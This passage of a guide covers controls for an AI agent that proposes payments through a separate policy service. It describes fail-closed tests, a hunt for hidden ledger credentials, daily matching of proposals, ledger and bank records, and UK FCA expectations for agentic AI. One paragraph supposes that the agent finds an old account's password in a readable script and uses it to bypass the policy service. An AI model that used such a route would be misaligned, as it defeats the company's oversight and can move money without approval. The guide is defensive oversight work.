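The same procedure works for a tax payment or a payment to a supplier who would otherwise stop deliveries that evening. No one should give the agent a temporary write key to save time, because such keys tend to stay active after the emergency ends. The company should rehearse the fallback at least once a year, because the two employees' bank logins may have expired.

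It should also test that the service fails closed. Jing's benchmark includes 32 cases with something deliberately broken, such as a missing or corrupted rule file, a log that the system can't write to, or a malformed request. In a test copy, the example company can rename the rule file, fill the log's disk and disconnect the supplier records, confirming each time that the service pays nothing. After each repair, a genuine invoice should go through again.

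### Looking for a way around the service

Jing found all four defects in Jing's system by running tests, not by reviewing the design. Jing wrote both the system and the tests, so an outside reviewer might have found some of the defects from the design alone. Still, a diagram that shows only one route into the ledger is weak evidence that no other route exists.

The most direct test is to try to write to the ledger with the agent's own credential, which the accounting system should refuse. The request must otherwise be valid, because the system also refuses requests with missing fields, regardless of permissions. The tester therefore sends the request to a test copy of the system with the policy service's credential, confirms that it succeeds, and then sends it again with the agent's.

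On the live system, the tester should use a $1 payment between two of the company's own accounts, so that an unexpected success does no harm. The test should run from the agent's machine, where the network block should stop the connection, and from a machine the block doesn't cover, where the accounting system should reject the credential. A test run only from the agent's machine could miss a credential that has far too much access, because the block would stop the connection first. The test takes little enough effort to run every night, and it is also worth running immediately after a change to the network or user permissions.

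That test covers only the credential the company knows about. To find others, staff need to list every identity that can write to the ledger or move money. The example company might find 12: the policy service, seven employees, the payroll software, a program that imports bank transactions, the accounting vendor's support login, and an account called `migration-2021` that nobody recognizes. If that last account still works and its password is in an old script that the agent can read, the agent can bypass the policy service. The list should also include anyone who can grant write access or edit the ledger's database directly, since they can write to the ledger without appearing among its users.

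### Matching the records each day

A list of identities can be incomplete, so the company also needs to look for writes that have already happened. Each day it can match three records: the proposals that the policy service executed, the entries in the ledger, and the bank statement. Here is a very quiet day:

| Item | Executed proposal | Ledger entry | Bank statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| `INV-9301` | $4,200 | $4,200 | $4,200 |
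| `INV-9302` | $1,400 | $1,400 | $1,400 |
| `INV-9303` | $1,900 | $1,900 | $1,900 |
| `INV-9304` | $2,500 | $2,500 | None |
| Account ending 6650 | None | None | $2,500 |
| Total | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

All three totals agree, so a clerk who compared only the totals would find nothing wrong. Matching the records line by line shows that the bank hasn't paid `INV-9304` and has paid $2,500 to an account that appears in neither of the other records. Someone may have changed the account number after the service sent the payment. Or the invoice payment may be late, and someone may have made the other payment with a key that the company doesn't know about. Staff should hold automatic payments and ask the bank which login sent the $2,500. The bank can answer that only if the policy service has its own login.

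The match should compare account numbers as well as amounts and invoice numbers, because a redirected payment can carry the right reference. It also has to run in both directions. A false $15,000 journal entry never appears on a bank statement because it moves no money, so staff will find it only by starting from the ledger and looking for the proposal behind each entry. Changes to supplier bank details need the same check, since rule 3 depends on them.

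Many unmatched items will be legitimate. Bank fees, customer receipts and payments that employees made by hand have no proposal, so staff match them to other records, such as the bank's fee schedule or the employee's approval. A payment sent at 4:55 p.m. may appear on the next day's statement. The company can allow one working day for such delays and then investigate any items that are still unmatched.

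Matching finds a bypass only after the money has gone, so its value depends on how often the match is run. A thief who took $2,500 every working day would collect about $52,500 before a monthly match and perhaps $5,000 before a daily one. The person who runs the match shouldn't be able to make payments or post entries, and the matching program should get the statement directly from the bank with a read-only key. To test the match, someone can post a labeled $1 entry directly to the ledger once a quarter, without telling the person who runs the match, and check whether it appears as an exception the next day.

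### What the FCA expects

A regulator may also want test results and daily matches as evidence. In the UK, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026) on October 19, and guidance for firms, technology providers and social media platforms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) on November 24.

The examples, which include 20 short case studies, are advice and create no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The existing rulebook still binds firms. Buzzacott's *The FCA's approach to AI* lists the relevant chapters of the FCA's rules on systems and controls (SYSC), which cover general organization (SYSC 4), risk controls (SYSC 7), outsourcing and operational risk (SYSC 8 and 13) and operational resilience (SYSC 15A), though not every chapter applies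 to every firm. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named individuals accountable, and the Consumer Duty protects retail customers. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the FCA can impose fines, ban individuals from regulated work, censure firms publicly or prosecute for breaches of existing requirements.

None of this binds the example company, which isn't a financial firm. The October examples would cover a UK bank that used the same agent for its own invoices, because they also include AI in a regulated firm's internal operations, whether the firm built or bought it.

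In November the FCA told firms to show that they understand their systems, "the degree of autonomy those systems have", the risks, and the controls that manage those risks "in real time and in stress situations". A firm with a policy service can show much of this from its records, though the FCA doesn't prescribe one. The right-hand column below lists the rules that seem most relevant to each request.

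| What an assessor may ask for | Evidence the firm could show | Advice or binding |
|---|---|---|
| An accountable senior manager who takes reasonable steps to understand the risks | The manager's name and the record of rule changes | Binding under the senior managers regime |
| How much the agent can do without a person | The token's permissions, the list of identities that can write, the rules and the limits | FCA expectation, backed by SYSC 4 and 7 |
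| Controls that work in real time and under stress | Results of the direct-write and failure tests, and how long the last stop took | FCA expectation, backed by SYSC 7 and, for firms it covers, 15A |
| Tests of a vendor's claims | The firm's own results with the vendor's product | Advice, but the firm stays responsible for outsourced work |
| A fallback if a model or supplier fails | The date and result of the last rehearsal | Advice, backed by SYSC 15A for firms it covers |

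The poor practice in the October examples mostly involved doing things late or not at all. According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, some firms set up governance only after they had deployed an AI tool, so nobody knew where to take a problem when one arose. Others relied on vendors' assurances without testing them. One firm had built a product around a single model and had to redesign the product when the developer retired the model. A firm that keeps the rules and the write credential outside the model can replace the model without rewriting its payment policy, but it would still have to check how many bad proposals the new model makes.

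The FCA also warns firms against relying too heavily on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes. If people keep having to step in, the firm should consider changing the model or how it is used, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). An assessor could therefore ask what the firm changed after its approvers repeatedly rejected the same kind of proposal. The FCA also wants compliance, risk and audit staff to have the authority to intervene.

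Reporting duties are less settled. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA has said its existing rules on major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. One doctored invoice that the policy service referred to a person probably wouldn't be significant, but a forgotten key that had given an agent write access to a bank's ledger for a year might well be, even if the agent never used it. A firm will find such discoveries easier to report later if it starts recording them now.

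Banks also have to decide how to handle their customers' agents. The FCA expects firms to work out how to recognize an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do, according to The Paypers. It has also asked them to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all, and who would be liable if they did.
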